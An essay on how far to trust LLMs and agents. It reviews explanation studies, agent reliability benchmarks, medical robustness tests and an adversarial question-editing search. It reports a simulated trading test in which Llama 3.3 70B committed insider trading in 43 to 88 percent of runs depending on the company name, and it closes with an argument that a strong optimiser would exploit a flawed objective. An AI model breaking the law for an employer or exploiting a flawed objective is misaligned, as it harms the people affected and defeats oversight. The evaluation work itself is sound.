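Chatbots often show reasoning with an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether the reasoning helps people spot wrong answers. They gave high-school graduates eight exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry that most of them couldn't solve. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, which was right in four cases and wrong in four. Five groups saw different amounts of explanation, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The table gives percentages, with the difference in percentage points.

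| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's judgement, and that written reasoning persuades without informing. Their figures don't support the second claim. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones, so it helped people tell the two apart as much as the two-sided arguments did.

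Two-sided arguments may still be the better choice when accepting a wrong answer is the more serious mistake. But each group had only 25 people. If we treat their judgements as independent, the 95 percent interval for the effect on acceptance of wrong answers runs from a 7-point increase to a 21-point decrease.

The study is much clearer about the level of error. People in every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, so reading an explanation is a weak check. Longer explanations may make it weaker. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that extra length raised users' confidence even when accuracy didn't improve. Users were better at judging whether answers were right when the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence.

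### Agents that succeed only some of the time

It is harder to judge how far to trust a system that acts on its own, because one success shows little about the next attempt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that need web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the study used the 26 tasks with verified answers. Each agent attempted every task five times. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

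For one task, their measure of consistency is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. The scale is harsh, but a user would notice the inconsistency too. An agent with an independent 90 percent chance of success on each task completes five tasks in a row only 59 percent of the time.

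The agents coped well when a tool failed or a database changed its format. Many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, although the newest models were modestly better. The rewording score is the accuracy after rewording divided by the accuracy before, so it doesn't show gains and losses that cancel out. GPT-4o wrote the new wordings, and some of them may have changed the task.

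Users can rely on an agent's stated confidence only if it has two properties, calibration and discrimination, which Rabanser and colleagues measured separately. Calibration means that when an agent reports 80 percent confidence, it succeeds about 80 percent of the time. Discrimination means that its confidence is higher on tasks where it succeeds than on tasks where it fails. An agent that reports 80 percent on every task and succeeds on 80 percent of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence can't show a user which results to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in newer models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

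### Three answers from medicine

Studies of medical use give very different impressions of how much wording matters. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) changed the input text by adding typos, deleting words or replacing words with others that sound alike. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a medical version of BERT, on judging the mood of short texts and sorting medical abstracts. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about patients' notes.

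| Change in the score | Share of 270 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Rose | 14.1% |
| Fell by less than 5% | 41.9% |
| Fell by 5 to 50% | 38.5% |
| Fell by more than half | 5.6% |

The researchers call this notable robustness, because the score rose or stayed nearly the same in 56 percent of comparisons. In the other 44 percent, it fell by at least 5 percent, which might concern a hospital. But the edits were heavy. Even the mildest setting altered about a tenth of the text, and the harshest altered up to half.

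The 270 comparisons also count the same answers several times, because the researchers scored each of the 72 combinations of model, task and edit by three or four measures. Deleting words did the most harm, but a deletion is often not a harmless edit. One example removes "icterus" from a question about a patient's "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the eyes, and a careful reader would have trouble with the edited question too.

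Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) report far worse results in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*. They used MedQA, a set of medical exam questions on which 16 models had a median score of 86 percent. For each model, they took 100 questions that it had answered correctly. An AI program then edited the questions over up to five rounds, choosing each edit based on the model's earlier replies. By the end, the models had answered 94 percent of the questions wrong. Even the most robust model, o4-mini, got 69 percent wrong. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have overtaken them.

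A search that keeps editing a question until the model fails will produce a high failure rate. If each edit had an independent 43 percent chance of causing an error, five edits would cause at least one error on 94 percent of the questions. Most of the models failed within three rounds, so the real chance per edit was probably higher than 43 percent, but 94 percent is still not the failure rate for a single edit.

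The search also mixed two kinds of edit. Some, such as inverting the question, change the right answer, while others add an irrelevant story that should make no difference. A rate that combines them can't show whether a model is under-sensitive or over-sensitive.

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, asked whether such edits resemble anything that happens in a clinic. They reviewed 33 studies and judged 11 to be realistic, 19 unrealistic and 3 mixed. Fifteen of the 19 involved trying to deceive the model, for instance by asking it to explain why a wrong option was correct. An early version of Pan and colleagues' study is one of the 15.

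An honest mistake, such as a patient misremembering a dose, would count as realistic. Some classifications are debatable. For example, the reviewers count the study by Kim and colleagues as realistic, even though it describes a patient with no brain.

The results of Joshi and colleagues and of Pan and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A hostile search can show whether a weakness exists, which matters if users may try to mislead the system. To learn how often ordinary users will run into it, a tester needs the kinds of edits found in real messages, at about their real frequency. Joshi and colleagues cite an estimate that 14 percent of health searches contain a typo, so a test with typos in every question will overstate the average harm.

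### A company name that changes the decision

A business might let a model make decisions as well as answer questions. In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) had seven models act as a trading agent at a simulated company facing bankruptcy. A colleague shares a secret tip about a merger and adds that management would disapprove of using it. Buying shares based on the tip would be insider trading. The researchers wrote 36 versions of the scenario that kept this dilemma but changed names, phrasing or punctuation, and ran each version 300 times.

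Llama 3.3 70B broke the law at very different rates depending on the name of the company it worked for.

| Company name | Runs with insider trading |
|---|---|
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |

With 300 runs per name, the 95 percent margin on each rate is at most 6 points, so chance can't explain a 45-point gap. The name hardly matters to the decision about this model, because a system that breaks the law in 43 percent of runs shouldn't be allowed to trade. It matters more for testing, because three of the seven models never broke the law under some wordings but did so in 70 to 88 percent of runs under others. Someone who tested only one of the safe wordings, even 300 times, would have seen no violations.

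GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade on the tip under every wording. Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* cautions that this alone doesn't establish general robustness, and the arithmetic of log-odds supports that caution. Changing the name from Meridian to Phoenix moved Llama's log-odds by about 2.3. The same shift in a model that breaks the law in 0.25 percent of runs would raise its rate only to 2.4 percent. A model can therefore be just as sensitive to a name as Llama and look almost unaffected, because its usual answer is far from the threshold.

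### A procedure for deciding

Suppose an insurer wants a model to decide 10,000 travel claims a year. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Read past claims and list the words that change the right decision. Here they might include "before" and "after" the policy began, "not", the type of cover and the amount.
2. Write minimal pairs for each of these words, along with harmless rewordings taken from real claims. Run them with the same prompt, model and settings that the finished system will use, and look at selectivity and the noise floor as well as accuracy.
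3. Work out how high the failure rate could be, given the number of tests.
4. Multiply that rate by the number of claims and the cost of an error.
5. Decide which claims a person must check and which changes will require a new test.

The third step matters most when the system makes no mistakes at all. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent pairs produce no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit $U$ is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

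$$(1-U)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Pairs with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

So a perfect result on 300 pairs still allows about 100 wrong decisions a year. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't show that. If one pair fails, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula to tests for harmful output. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73 percent chance of passing a 313-prompt test without a failure.

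The formula requires independent pairs that resemble the real cases. If a test uses ten variations on each of 30 claims, and the model always treats the variations of a claim alike, the 300 pairs count as only 30 and the limit is 9.5 percent. Running one prompt 300 times gives a limit for that prompt alone, so testing a single wording could have misled a tester in the insider-trading study.

A job with several decisive words needs more tests. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a separate limit for each critical check and allows automatic processing only if every check passes. To be 95 percent confident about five words together, the insurer can require 99 percent confidence for each. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent then takes 459 clean pairs per word instead of 299.

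For the fourth step, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. If a wrong decision costs £500, 100 wrong decisions a year cost £50,000. If the failure rate is 1 percent and a reviewer catches 80 percent of errors, each review saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × £500 = £4. Reviewing every claim makes sense only if each review costs less than £4, although the insurer can review just the claims that contain a decisive word.

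However, an average can hide a rare, very expensive error. Ninety-nine errors of £10 and one of £50,000 cost about £510 each on average, almost the same as a hundred errors of £500. The insurer should therefore set a separate rule for severe cases, such as requiring a person to approve any large claim. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for the same reason.

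Small errors in estimating a system's accuracy can also change how people work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a mathematical model of a worker who uses a system that is right 65 percent of the time. The worker may rely on the system too much if they believe the figure is 70 percent, but if they believe it is 60 percent, they do more of the work by hand and lose some of the benefit.

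Pan, Hong and Xie point out that evidence from one configuration may not hold after a change to the model, prompt or tools. The insurer should keep the test set private and run it again after each change.

### When an unreliable system is still useful

A system can be worth using even if it makes mistakes, because the people it would replace or assist make them too, as the human raters on CORE-100 did. A fair comparison includes testing the people who now do the job on the same pairs. If the insurer's staff miss a decisive word in 3 percent of claims, a system whose error rate has an upper limit of 1 percent is an improvement.

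Employees tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas a model may make the same mistake on every similar claim until someone notices.

The case for using brittle models is much stronger where their output is easy to check. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the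 result by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

With such a proof, nobody has to judge whether the model is generally reliable, because Lean rejects an invalid step however convincing it looks. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended conjecture, so someone still has to read it. If one symbol is wrong, Lean may certify a proof of something else. Still, the statement and its definitions are tiny compared with a proof of this length, so formal checking leaves people far fewer critical words to read.

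Ordinary work sometimes allows similar checks. A programmer can run tests on code, an accountant can recalculate a total, and a lawyer can open the cited case. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their output before it takes effect. The same assistant may be unacceptable if its output goes straight to a customer.

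But the check must be able to expose the error. Gong and colleagues found that asking a second model to review a draft is a poor check if that model can see the draft's conclusion. Some questions, such as which of two treatments will suit a patient better, have no quick check. For those, how far to trust the system has to depend on the limit on its failure rate and the harm a mistake could do.

### Could one wrong variable be disastrous?

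Some writers on AI safety worry about a much larger version of the one-word error. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values have many parts and that losing just one could ruin the future. For example, a powerful AI with every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with a single excellent experience, repeated forever.

An invented example shows what the argument depends on. A system divides ten units of resources between two things that people care about, $x$ and $y$, but its objective includes only $x$. The last two columns show how good the result is for people, first if they need both, and then if one can fully replace the other.

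| $x$ | $y$ | Value if people need both, $\sqrt{xy}$ | Value if either will do, $x+y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A weak optimiser that moves from the first row to the second does almost no harm. A strong one goes to the last row and destroys everything of value, but only if people need both things. The argument therefore holds only if the objective leaves out a value that nothing else can replace, and the system is strong enough to push that objective to the extreme.

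Critics doubt that both conditions will hold. Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), points out that AI systems have learned to produce realistic human faces, which are also complicated and easy to get wrong, and questions whether advanced systems will pursue goals so single-mindedly. Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), adds that GPT-4 already judges ordinary moral situations quite well. Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty was always in getting a machine to act on its knowledge of what people value, not in getting it to have that knowledge.

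Word tests can't settle this dispute. A model that correctly answers both versions of every pair has shown that it can use the decisive words, which is evidence of understanding, but it could still pursue a different goal when it acts. A model that misses the difference between a couch and a lamp may have overlooked a fact, and its error reveals little about its goals.

Random testing is also a poor guide to what a strong optimiser will do. Suppose one plan in 10,000 scores very well on a flawed objective but would be terrible for people. A random test of 300 plans will miss all such plans 97 percent of the time. An optimiser that searches 100,000 plans for the highest score will almost certainly find one and choose it because of the flaw.
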